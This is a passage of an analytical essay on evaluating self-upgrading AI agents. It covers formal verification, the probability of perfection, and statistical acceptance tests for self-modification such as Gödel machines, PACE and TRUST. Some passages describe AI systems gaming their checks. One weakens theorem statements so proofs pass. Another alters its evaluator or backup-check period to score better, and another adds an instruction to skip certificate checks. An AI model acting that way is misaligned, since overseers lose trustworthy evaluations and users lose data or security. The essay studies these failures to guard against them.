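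Recovery depends on the kind of failure. Each car crash directly harms only the people nearby, although a death in 2018 ended Uber's driverless programme and a serious injury in 2023 led Cruise to stop driverless operation. The server company can restore a failed server from a good copy, unless the agent has damaged the copies too. But a gradual release doesn't protect against a fault triggered by a particular date, because every copy of the system fails at once.

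The candidate also has to stay the same throughout the release. If the agent modifies itself every week, each version reaches only about 30 copies before the next one replaces it. Each new version then has to start its record from zero, unless the company can justify carrying over some of the earlier record.

So the company could use a gradual release to find faults that cause visible, repairable failures on one server at a time. If a failure could permanently destroy backups or affect every customer in the same hour, the company would need other evidence before releasing the candidate to even one server.

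## Proof: evidence that a change contains no fault

Mathematical proof can supply some of that evidence. Running a program on a sample of inputs reveals something about how often it fails, while proving a property of the program covers every input and can show that it has no fault of that kind. For example, the company could run the server agent's backup tool for years to see whether it ever deletes the last good copy of a file, or it could prove from the code that no sequence of commands leads to such a deletion.

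In *formal verification*, engineers write a *specification*, which describes in a precise logical language what a program must do, and then prove that the code meets it. Software called a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), checks every step of the proof. The effort depends on how complicated the program and its specification are. It doesn't grow as the permitted failure rate shrinks, because the proof's conclusion contains no failure rate.

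### The probability of perfection

Even a checked proof leaves some doubt, because the specification may be wrong or the proof may leave out part of the system. Engineers can express this doubt through a *probability of perfection*, the probability that the system has no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, prefer "perfection" to "correctness" because engineers judge correctness against an often very detailed specification. If that specification is dangerous, a program that implements it faithfully is correct but not perfect.

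A particular program is either perfect or not, so Littlewood and Rushby define the probability of perfection over all the programs that the same kind of development might have produced for the same problem. It is the share of those programs that would never fail.

Let P be this probability, and let q be the chance that the system fails on one demand if it does have a fault. As Rushby and colleagues show, the probability of surviving n independent demands is

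P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same, so the chance of survival never falls below P. For a system with a small but non-zero pfd, that chance keeps falling towards zero. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of a system that must handle 10,000 demands in its lifetime. Engineers who want to be 90% sure that it will never fail can either show that its pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ or justify a 90% probability of perfection. The table extends the comparison to longer lifetimes.

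| Demands | Chance of no failure if the pfd is 10⁻⁵ | If the probability of perfection is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | at least 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% | at least 90% |
| 1 million | 0.005% | at least 90% |

A 90% floor on the probability of no fault wouldn't satisfy passengers on its own. If there is a 10% chance of a fault that brings down one flight in a hundred, the first flight has a one in a thousand chance of crashing. But 500 test flights without a failure, a modest amount of testing, would reduce the probability that the aircraft has such a fault from 10% to less than 0.1%.

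Unlike a failure rate, perfection doesn't depend on the operational profile. A system without faults never fails at any site, as long as the range of demands and the right responses to them stay the same. A proof can also cover defects that take a long time to cause a failure. For example, a proof that a counter never overflows rules out an overflow after 248 days.

However, the proof has to describe the counter as the machine actually handles it. In his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved that a short search program was correct, but the proof assumed that whole numbers could grow without limit. On a real computer, the program can fail when the list has about a billion entries or more. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the version in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that it had contained the same fault for about nine years.

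Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to justify a value for P. The first uses the record of similar products from the same process, as does *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*. The second starts from the number of faults that engineers expect before verification. If they expect an average of half a fault and verification catches 95% of faults, an average of about 0.025 faults remain, so the chance that the product has no faults is roughly 97.5%.

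Both arguments need past products known to be free of faults, and nobody can know that for certain. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore treat a product with a long clean record as having a pfd so close to zero that the difference hardly matters over the period in question. But the data are poor, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

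### Multiplying a failure probability by a doubt

The protection system at Sizewell B has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for a believable claim of perfection. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might plausibly claim that its design has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to combine a tested pfd for a complex channel, A, with a probability of perfection for a simple one, B.

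The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail, which can't happen if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The system's pfd is then at most

(pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵.

Two channels tend to fail on the same hard demands, as duplicate programs do, so multiplying their pfds is not a valid way to get the probability that both fail. Whether channel B is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault, doesn't depend on the demand. If A's pfd and B's probability of imperfection are known, learning that A has failed on a particular demand therefore doesn't change the chance that B is imperfect.

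In practice, assessors have only beliefs about the two probabilities, and those beliefs may be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the reactor, an assessor will start to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that some shared mistake defeats both channels:

C + (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

They set C at 10⁻⁵, the lowest figure British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common causes. With the same values for A and B, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the calculation with a 0.1% chance that B is imperfect and gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A tenfold improvement in B therefore cuts the total by less than half, and no improvement in either channel can bring it below C. To claim a total below 10⁻⁵, engineers need better evidence about what the channels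 share, especially their safety requirements.

A system's requirements can make its backup ineffective, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying to London in 2005. Two of its engines stopped because a faulty computer had failed to move fuel from other tanks. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

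The product also works for systems that run continuously. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood consider control systems that fail by missing a deadline, and multiply A's hourly failure rate by the probability that B is imperfect.

The company could protect its backups this way, with the server agent, which changes often, as channel A and a small guard program as channel B. The guard would block any command that would delete the last good copy of a file. The candidate's 1,000 hours without a failure support a rate of at most one failure in 333 hours. If there is a 1% chance that the guard is imperfect, the combination supports a rate of at most one lost last copy in 33,300 hours, ignoring mistakes that both channels share. Testing the candidate alone to that level would take 100,000 hours. If the agent can't modify the guard,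 the evidence for the guard still applies after every upgrade to the agent.

If a guard is very small, the company might be able to test every possible input instead of proving the guard correct. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated system that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, which 32 such cores could test in under four hours. Adding one more 8-bit number would extend that to 39 days. Testing every input shows that the program is perfect only if it keeps no memory of earlier inputs and the test oracle is correct.

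Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found that the worst-case assumption about B can lead to an absurdly optimistic result. Suppose A fails once in testing and B handles the same demand correctly. Under the assumption, an imperfect B would have failed too, so B must be perfect. In Popov's example, this single failure raises the probability that B is perfect from 50% to 100%.

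This is a serious objection to building the assumption into a prior and then updating that prior on test results. It is less serious for the original bound, in which assessors use all their evidence to judge each channel before multiplying. Popov also warns against recording only whether the whole system failed. If B fails while A works, such a record counts the demand as a success, even though B's failure shows that B is imperfect.

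### The dispute over aircraft software

DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on software, sets 71 development assurance objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 26 for the lowest of the four levels that Rushby and colleagues list. Meeting these objectives doesn't justify assigning the software a failure rate.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) defend this approach in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They argue that the usual formulas wrongly assume that a program has the same chance of success on every run. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Under the zero-failure bound, those hours would have supported a claim of at most one failure in 11,680 hours.

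The example is a slow defect, and Daniels and Tudor are right that the exponential formula doesn't apply to it. Ladkin and Littlewood attach many of the same conditions to their own use of statistics. The two pairs disagree about what to do when those conditions don't hold. Daniels and Tudor would rely on formal methods wherever feasible, backed by testing or simulation.

Their best evidence is the service record. They report that in nearly 30 years, no passenger flight had ended in the loss of the aircraft because software developed to DO-178C or its predecessor failed to implement its requirements. They also cite a 2018 trial on car software with 48 planted errors. All three methods found all 48, but a formal tool was 60% to 80% faster and also found an error that hadn't been planted. Tudor's company makes the tool. The trial measured how quickly people found errors, not how reliable the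 software was afterwards.

The service record leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway partly because its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs registered weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor conclude that the weakness lies in the requirements. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, the record is good evidence that such software is correct, but these accidents show that it isn't always perfect.

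Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good practices aim to avoid faults, remove them and prove their absence, so an assessor should treat them as evidence that a program has no faults. They are not direct evidence that a program with faults will fail less often than a stated rate. Rushby and colleagues use this argument to explain why aviation's approach works. They argue that each extra objective the software meets makes engineers more confident that it has no serious faults. They proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a particular group of objectives would ever fail from the faults those objectives target.

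Littlewood and Strigini have the better argument, because the record Daniels and Tudor cite is itself a statistic. It shows how often the products of a certain process have failed, which is what an assessor needs to estimate a probability of perfection.

Refusing to give any figure can also misdirect safety work. Ashmore describes a system that fails if a mechanical part C fails, or if a program A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B's failure rate is 10⁻² and C's is 10⁻⁵. If engineers give A an implausibly low rate such as 10⁻³¹, C looks like the main danger. If they can justify only 10⁻² for A, then A and B fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate for C, so they deserve attention first.

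### What verified software has shown in use

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates programs written in C into processor instructions. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that the translated program behaves as the original should. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no translation errors in its verified parts.

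Testers found bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover at the time. They also found that CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the processor's format, because its formal description of the processor omitted the limit.

The operating system kernel seL4 controls how programs share a computer. Testing had found 16 faults in its roughly 8,700 lines of C by the time Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified it, and the verification found another 144. Their 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written machine code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. A separate proof that seL4 keeps programs' data apart doesn't cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations.

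In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults in three verified distributed systems. The faults were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code that connected the systems to the outside world, and none were in the verified protocols.

Proof thus seems to remove nearly all the faults from the part of a system that it covers, so the main remaining risk is that the proof's assumptions are false. For example, an ordinary proof about a program assumes that radiation won't corrupt the computer's data, but Airbus suspects that radiation did corrupt data in the 2025 A320 upset. These examples are few and all come from expert teams, so they can't show how often verified software in general is perfect.

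### Proofs that AI writes

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and the effort required has kept verified software rare. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes this to the need to write proofs by hand. It reports that a general coding agent, Claude Code, can prove whole lemmas in Coq with better results than earlier systems built around specialised search and repair.

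Paraskevopoulou used Claude Code to verify one stage of a compiler in about 96 hours (*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, 2026). The template was an existing proof for a closely related stage, which had taken human experts several months. Paraskevopoulou guided the work but wrote none of the new proof. The theorem covers only programs that eventually finish, so it wouldn't apply to a program meant to run indefinitely, like the server agent.

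AI-written proofs can now be very long. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

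A computer checks all 17 million lines of such a proof, so people don't have to read them to trust it. They do have to read the statement it proves. The Riemann hypothesis is short, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for well over a century. A backup tool's specification is longer and newer, and an upgrade may change it.

An AI that can edit the statement it is proving may finish the proof by making the statement easier to prove. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) warns that with a weakened theorem or an extra precondition, a proof can pass the checker yet establish the wrong property. Reviewers can look for such changes by reading only the statements and definitions, which are far shorter than the proofs.

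*Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project in which ChatGPT helped to develop proofs about a two-tank system. The developers later compared the project with their original outline and found changes to definitions, assumptions and the claims themselves. They call this *theory drift*, a build-up of edits that each seemed acceptable. Their remedy includes checking that the AI edited only what it was allowed to, but a person still has to judge whether the specification describes the real system properly.

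Proof has an important advantage over testing when a system changes often, because after an upgrade the company can run the old proof against the new code but would have to repeat most of the test hours. However, *ProofCoder* (2026), which describes an AI system for writing proofs, notes that changes to a program can invalidate its existing proofs. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often this happens when the program's behaviour stays the same. They made 458 rewritten versions of small Lean programs, proved separately that each behaved like the original, and then tried the unaltered old proofs on them.

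When the rewriting moved code into a separate function, only 4% of the reference proofs supplied with the programs and 13% to 27% of the proofs by specialised AI models still worked. Mandiga and Li tried to repair some of the failed proofs by changing a single name, which worked for 51 of 54 reference proofs and 58 of 85 AI proofs. Every failure in this experiment was a false alarm, so a proof that fails after an upgrade is weak evidence that the upgrade is faulty. The programs were very short, though, and proofs for larger ones may be harder to repair.

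AI can also do the repairs. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) presents a system that fixes faults in a compiler and updates its correctness proofs when a fix affects them. An agent could use the same method on its own tools. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, goes further by requiring a proof before every change to itself.

### Why a neural network is harder to specify

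C programs and machine instructions both have mathematical definitions, so Leroy and colleagues could specify precisely what it means for CompCert's translation to behave like the original program. Engineers could verify the code that runs a neural network in a similar way, but that code only does arithmetic with the network's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. The weights largely determine how the network behaves, and nobody has written down what they should compute. Developers often train a network because they can't write rules for the task.

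Researchers have proved useful properties of small networks whose inputs have a clear physical meaning. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 artificial neurons and five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They could require, for instance, that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

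The server agent's main duty is to keep the data that customers will need. Its inputs are logs, messages and files, which don't contain that information, so no formula over them can express the duty exactly. The company could substitute a precise rule, such as keeping every backup for 30 days, but a customer may discover a loss on day 31. The guard is much easier to specify, because "never delete the last good copy" refers to files that a program can count, but the company still has to define a good copy. If the definition requires only that the file exists, the agent could replace every backup with an empty file, and even a perfectly verified guard wouldn't prevent this.

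## Self-upgrading agents: acceptance tests and the decision to commit

A verified guard can rule out a few precisely defined failures, but much of what the server agent should do is too hard to specify. The agent therefore usually has to decide whether to adopt a candidate on evidence weaker than proof. It makes this decision repeatedly, and each version can pass its faults on to the next.

### How risk adds up over many upgrades

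If each upgrade has an independent chance p of introducing a catastrophic fault, the chance that at least one of n upgrades does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 1%, this chance reaches one half after 69 upgrades and 99.996% after 1,000. To keep the total risk over 1,000 upgrades to 1%, the agent can allow each one a risk of only about 10⁻⁵. An agent would make 1,000 upgrades in 19 years at one a week, or in six weeks at one an hour.

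A stricter limit on the risk of accepting a bad upgrade lengthens the test less than proportionally. By the zero-failure bound, 3 million failure-free hours leave a 5% risk of passing a candidate that fails on average once in a million hours, and 11.5 million hours leave a risk of 10⁻⁵. But the agent would have to repeat the test for every upgrade, so 1,000 upgrades at the stricter limit would take 11.5 billion hours.

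Eliezer Yudkowsky took proof seriously partly because of accumulating risk. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), which introduces his research with Marcello Herreshoff, argues that self-modification should not carry a significant independent risk of catastrophe at each step. Every new test gives a bad candidate another chance to pass by luck. Risk does not accumulate this way with proofs, because whatever follows from true axioms is also true. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are wrong, the risk is still 1% after a thousand proofs.

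Yudkowsky concluded that average scores on test problems are unsuitable for judging changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to how an agent interprets its goals. He suggested using proof only for certain kinds of change, at some stages of an agent's development.

The argument is weaker if an upgrade also changes the specification, because each new specification adds its own uncertainty. It would also be weaker if agents became better at checking themselves. If the risk started at 1% and halved with each upgrade, the total risk across all upgrades would never exceed 2%. But the risk isn't guaranteed to fall, and it could rise if upgrades become more ambitious.

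### The Gödel machine and its successors

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposes the *Gödel machine*, an agent that can rewrite its own code. It starts with a *utility function*, which is a formula for how good an outcome is, and axioms about its hardware, code and environment. It searches systematically through possible proofs, and rewrites itself only when it finds a proof that making a particular change now is more useful than continuing to search for a better one. A rewrite can change any part of the code, and Schmidhuber's *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) adds that it may even destroy the part that searches for proofs.

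Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal because the machine has to compare making each change with continuing to search. But they are optimal only according to the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms misdescribed the company's servers, the machine could prove that a harmful change was useful.

Finding the proofs is the main practical difficulty. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Even an extra testing tool, which may seem certain to help a programming agent, can confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different setup. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, point out that a Gödel machine can handle uncertainty by reasoning about probabilities. But it would still need an accurate model of a complex learning system, and then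 a proof about that model.

An agent that relies on proofs also has trouble trusting a successor that does the same. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. In the simplest design, an agent can't approve a successor that uses the same system, because it can't prove that what the successor proves will be true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways around this in simplified settings, but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide.

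Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's work was part of a programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they observe that an agent can't predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, because an agent that could would already be as smart as the successor. It has to reason in general terms, for instance by showing that the successor will take only actions that the successor has proved safe. They thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but saw proof as the best model of such reasoning then available.

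Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, would not trust even extensive testing backed by intuition. They cite an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, but instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulator that modelled only the features that seemed relevant. A candidate could likewise exploit a feature of the real servers that the company's simulator lacks.

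Proofs may become more practical as AI gets better at writing them. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring self-modifications to come with proofs, and cites progress in verification and language models as the reason to try again.

### Deciding on one candidate

For now, most upgrades will have to go ahead without a proof or not at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the server agent's candidate has a defect that destroys a customer's backups once in a million hours, and a 90% chance that it has no serious defect. If λ is 10⁻⁶ and the candidate runs for t hours without a failure, the chance that it has the defect becomes

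0.1e^(−λt) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−λt))

Suppose also that the candidate would save the company $1 an hour compared with the incumbent, which doesn't have the defect. If g is the saving per hour, p the current chance of the defect and L the loss from one failure, adopting the candidate pays on average when

g > pλL

The last column of the table gives the value of L at which the two sides are equal.

| Failure-free hours | Chance of the defect | Break-even loss per failure |
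|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $10 million |
| 10,000 | 9.9% | $10.1 million |
| 100,000 | 9.1% | $10.9 million |
| 1 million | 3.9% | $25 million |
| 3 million | 0.55% | $182 million |

Completing a 10,000-hour test without a failure would change the company's decision only if a failure cost between $10 million and $10.1 million. The test would take more than a year on one copy of the system and would have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the defect.

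If p₀ is the chance of the defect before testing, the amount of failure-free running needed to justify adoption is

t = (1/λ) × ln[(p₀/(1 − p₀)) × (λL/g − 1)]

For a loss of $50 million, this is about 1.7 million hours. Whether such a test is worth its cost and delay depends on how widely the company would use the candidate. Suppose the company runs 1,000 copies for 125 days, or 3 million hours in total. At 10 cents an hour, the test costs $300,000. If the candidate passes, the expected loss falls from $5 to 28 cents an hour, leaving a net benefit of about 72 cents per hour of use.

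If another version is due a year from now, the candidate will have 240 days of useful life left after the test. Allowing for the chance that the candidate fails, the test is worth about $3,800 to a company that runs one server agent, so that company should keep the incumbent. A company that runs 1,000 agents would gain about $3.8 million, so it should test.

In some cases no feasible test would change the decision. If a failure costs less than $1 million, the company should adopt the candidate even if it certainly has the defect, because the expected loss is below $1 an hour. The defect might instead cause a failure only once in a billion hours but destroy every customer's data, at a cost of $50 billion. The expected loss before testing is again $5 an hour, but the company would need 1.7 billion failure-free hours to justify adoption, which would take 1,000 copies nearly 200 years. Short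 runs also can't change the decision if the defect takes longer than a run to appear.

Adopting the candidate adds less expected loss if the incumbent is also risky, and none if the incumbent is just as likely to have an equally bad defect. Keeping a copy of the incumbent to return to reduces the loss from failures that the company notices quickly and can repair, but it wouldn't restore destroyed backups. A company that couldn't survive a $50 billion loss should give that loss more weight than its expected cost.

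### Replacing proof with test scores

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* of Zhang and colleagues replaces the proof with programming tests. The agent rewrites its own Python code, while the language model that powers it stays fixed. In each of 80 rounds, a version of the agent proposed and made a change to itself. The researchers first tried each new version on 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, to check that it could still edit code. Versions that passed attempted 50 more tasks, and the most promising were tested on 200 in total. The success rate rose from 20% for the original agent to 50% for the best one.

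A test of that size can detect a 30-point gain but not a small one. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 200 tasks and about 13 with 60. Even a perfect score on 200 tasks would show only that the chance of failure was below about 1.5%.

Picking the best of many versions also tends to exaggerate the gain. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on a sample of 50 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original and the best version on the full benchmark, the rise was from 14.2% to 30.7%, nearly a third smaller. The remaining improvement seems genuine, because the agent that evolved only on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot.

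The experiment also shows a drawback of strict acceptance rules. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that rejected every decline would have blocked the line of versions that led to it. The Darwin Gödel Machine could use those ancestors because it kept every working version in an archive. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses which versions to develop based on whole branches of the family tree. A company could explore versions freely in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and apply a strict test only before a candidate replaces the incumbent.

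### Acceptance tests that allow for luck

The simplest acceptance test compares the two versions on a small set of problems and accepts the candidate if it scores higher. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) likens an agent that repeats this test hundreds of times to a researcher who tries many hypotheses on the same data and believes whichever look significant. Many of the accepted changes will have scored higher only by chance.

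PACE, the proposed replacement, works like a series of bets. Both versions attempt the same problems, and problems that both solve or both fail don't count. The test starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when only the candidate succeeds, and halves it when only the incumbent does. The agent adopts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, but a candidate with one loss needs ten wins.

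If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets don't increase the stake on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the agent can check the result after every problem without raising its error rate above 5%.

ZayxShawn tried both rules on small language models that could edit only their own instructions. When no real improvement was available, the simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run on mathematics problems, and 72% to 100% of them did not help in a larger check. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one change per run. In other runs, where one large improvement was available, PACE accepted only that improvement.

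The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so an agent that tries 1,000 useless changes could accept as many as 50 of them on average.

### An error budget for the agent's whole life

Statistical Gödel Machines limit the chance of *ever* accepting a change that brings no improvement. The company sets an *error budget* δ, the total probability of such a mistake, and the method allows the kth test an error probability of

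δ / [k(k + 1)]

These shares never add up to more than δ, however many tests are run. With a budget of 0.05, the first test gets 0.025 and the tenth gets about 0.00045. A test uses up its share even if the candidate is rejected.

To accept a candidate whose true gain is μ with probability 1 − β, Wu and colleagues show that it is enough to run more than n paired trials, where

n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

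and α is that test's share of the budget. If the tenth candidate completes one more task in every hundred than the incumbent, μ is 0.01. For a 90% chance of accepting it, β is 0.1 and

n = 20,000 × (2.77 + 1.52)² ≈ 370,000

If a task takes ten minutes, one copy of each version would need about seven years, but a thousand copies of each could finish in under three days. The number of trials needed depends far more on the size of the gain than on the number of earlier tests. Detecting the same one-point gain at the thousandth test would take about 630,000 trials, whereas detecting a gain of a tenth of a point at the tenth test would take 37 million.

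The formula gives a sufficient number of trials, but a better test may need far fewer. If the two versions get different results on only 3% of tasks, I should not count the other 97% as noise.

 A standard test that looks only at the disagreements would need roughly 6,500 trials.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier, using 25,000 paired trials for each test. The first candidate gained 11.9 percentage points and passed easily. The second had scored 0.43 points higher than its parent during development, but in the test it corrected 401 of its parent's errors and made 405 new ones, so the system kept the parent.

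The strictness isn't always worth the extra comparisons. In a simulated numerical task, accepting candidates after a quick screening led to at least one bad change in 76.5% of runs. Statistical Gödel Machines accepted no bad changes, but used about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each candidate separately at the 5% level also produced no bad changes, with slightly fewer comparisons than Statistical Gödel Machines.

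An agent with a fixed error budget may also stop improving. Wu and colleagues prove that if there is a limit to how much evidence each test can provide, the expected number of upgrades the agent will ever accept is finite. The agent can keep accepting upgrades by running larger and larger tests. If it starts a new budget instead, it loses the lifetime guarantee.

### Limiting the share of bad upgrades

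In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) considered a lifetime limit too conservative. Their method, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad. It uses bets like those in PACE, but the threshold for accepting a candidate depends on the agent's history. With a 30% budget spread over 30 rounds, the first candidate must multiply its stake by 100. If it succeeds, the next must multiply its stake by only 50. A language model then raises or lowers these thresholds according to how promising each candidate looks.

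Gao and colleagues compared several rules on three benchmarks with two language models, using 200 validation tasks in each case. The table shows averages over the six combinations. The last column shows the number of accepted updates that did not improve performance on separate test tasks.

| Acceptance rule | Final gain (percentage points) | Accepted updates with no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 23.6 | 45.59% |
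| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | None accepted |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% |

The two Statistical Gödel Machines accepted only three updates in total across all runs. This isn't surprising with so few tasks. By the formula above, 200 trials at the tenth test would be enough only if the gain were at least about 43 points.

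TRUST greatly reduced the share of bad updates, but its final scores averaged only about one point higher than those of the simplest rule, which did better in two of the six combinations. So most of the bad updates that the simplest rule accepted must have done little lasting damage. PACE accepted an even smaller share of bad updates than TRUST, but its scores were slightly lower.

The guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings Gao and colleagues used, TRUST guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates will lower the true score by 10 percentage points or more. Even that depends on a correction for reusing the same validation tasks, and Gao and colleagues don't know how to calculate the right size for it from data.

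Limiting the share of accepted upgrades that are bad is reasonable if bad upgrades are tolerable and good ones make up for them. It is a poor way to control catastrophes. If 2.78% of accepted upgrades were bad, an agent that accepted 1,000 upgrades would accept about 28 bad ones.

### Limiting how complex the agent can become

An agent can also go wrong by making itself too flexible for the data it has. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a program that separates two kinds of data point with a polynomial curve and can raise the curve's degree whenever this seems useful. If the points lie on a line, a polynomial of degree 49 can match any labels on 50 of them, including wrong ones. Each increase in degree may improve the fit to the existing data while making the program worse at classifying new points.

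Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its general guarantee that it can learn from enough data if and only if a fixed limit bounds the *capacity*, or flexibility, of all the models its rule could lead it to. They propose accepting a candidate only if it beats the incumbent by a set margin on separate validation data and its capacity stays below a cap that depends on the amount of training data.

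The second gate addresses a problem that a series of successful tests could hide. But the theorem concerns average error and assumes that all the data come independently from one unchanging distribution.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these guarantees concern average performance on a stated distribution of tasks. Suppose a candidate completes 91% of tasks instead of 90%, but destroys a customer's backups once in 100,000 tasks. In 370,000 trials, it would probably do so three or four times. If the score counts each loss as one failed task, these losses lower the average by only a thousandth of a percentage point, and the agent will probably adopt the candidate.

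The company could penalise lost backups more heavily. If losing one is as bad as failing 10,000 ordinary tasks, a one-in-a-million chance per task of losing a backup cancels a one-point gain. Ruling out that chance at the error level of the tenth test would require the candidate to complete 7.7 million tasks without losing a backup. The testing limit therefore applies again once the score reflects how bad a catastrophe is. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result "does not bound catastrophic tail losses".

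Each trial ends when its task does, so the tests also miss defects that take longer to appear. An upgrade may also change which tasks the agent is given. If customers give a faster agent harder tasks, the old distribution of tasks no longer describes its use.

The guarantees also require an evaluator that the agent can't alter. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer. A candidate that passes under the old rules still can't change them. If an upgrade to the server agent shortened the period over which the company checks for lost backups from three months to one day, later candidates would score better without being any safer.

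Bad tasks can introduce a fault into a system even when the evaluator is unaltered. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can modify both an agent and the procedure for improving it. Some of the benchmark tasks used website certificates that no recognised authority had issued. The system responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

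### Evidence beyond the test score

An agent considering its own upgrade can read the candidate's code as well as run it and count failures. A good review may provide as much evidence as a great deal of testing. Suppose a review would catch nine out of ten defects like the one that destroys backups. If it finds nothing, the chance of the defect falls from 10% to 1.1%. Testing alone would need 2.3 million failure-free hours to achieve the same reduction. The review would be just as useful against a defect that causes a failure once in a billion hours, because the reviewer doesn't have to wait for the failure to happen.

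The company would have to measure how many defects the review catches, perhaps by planting some, but real defects may be harder to spot than planted ones. An agent that reviews its own work may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault. Reading the upgrade is much less useful when it changes a neural network's weights, since nobody can yet work out most of a network's behaviour from them.

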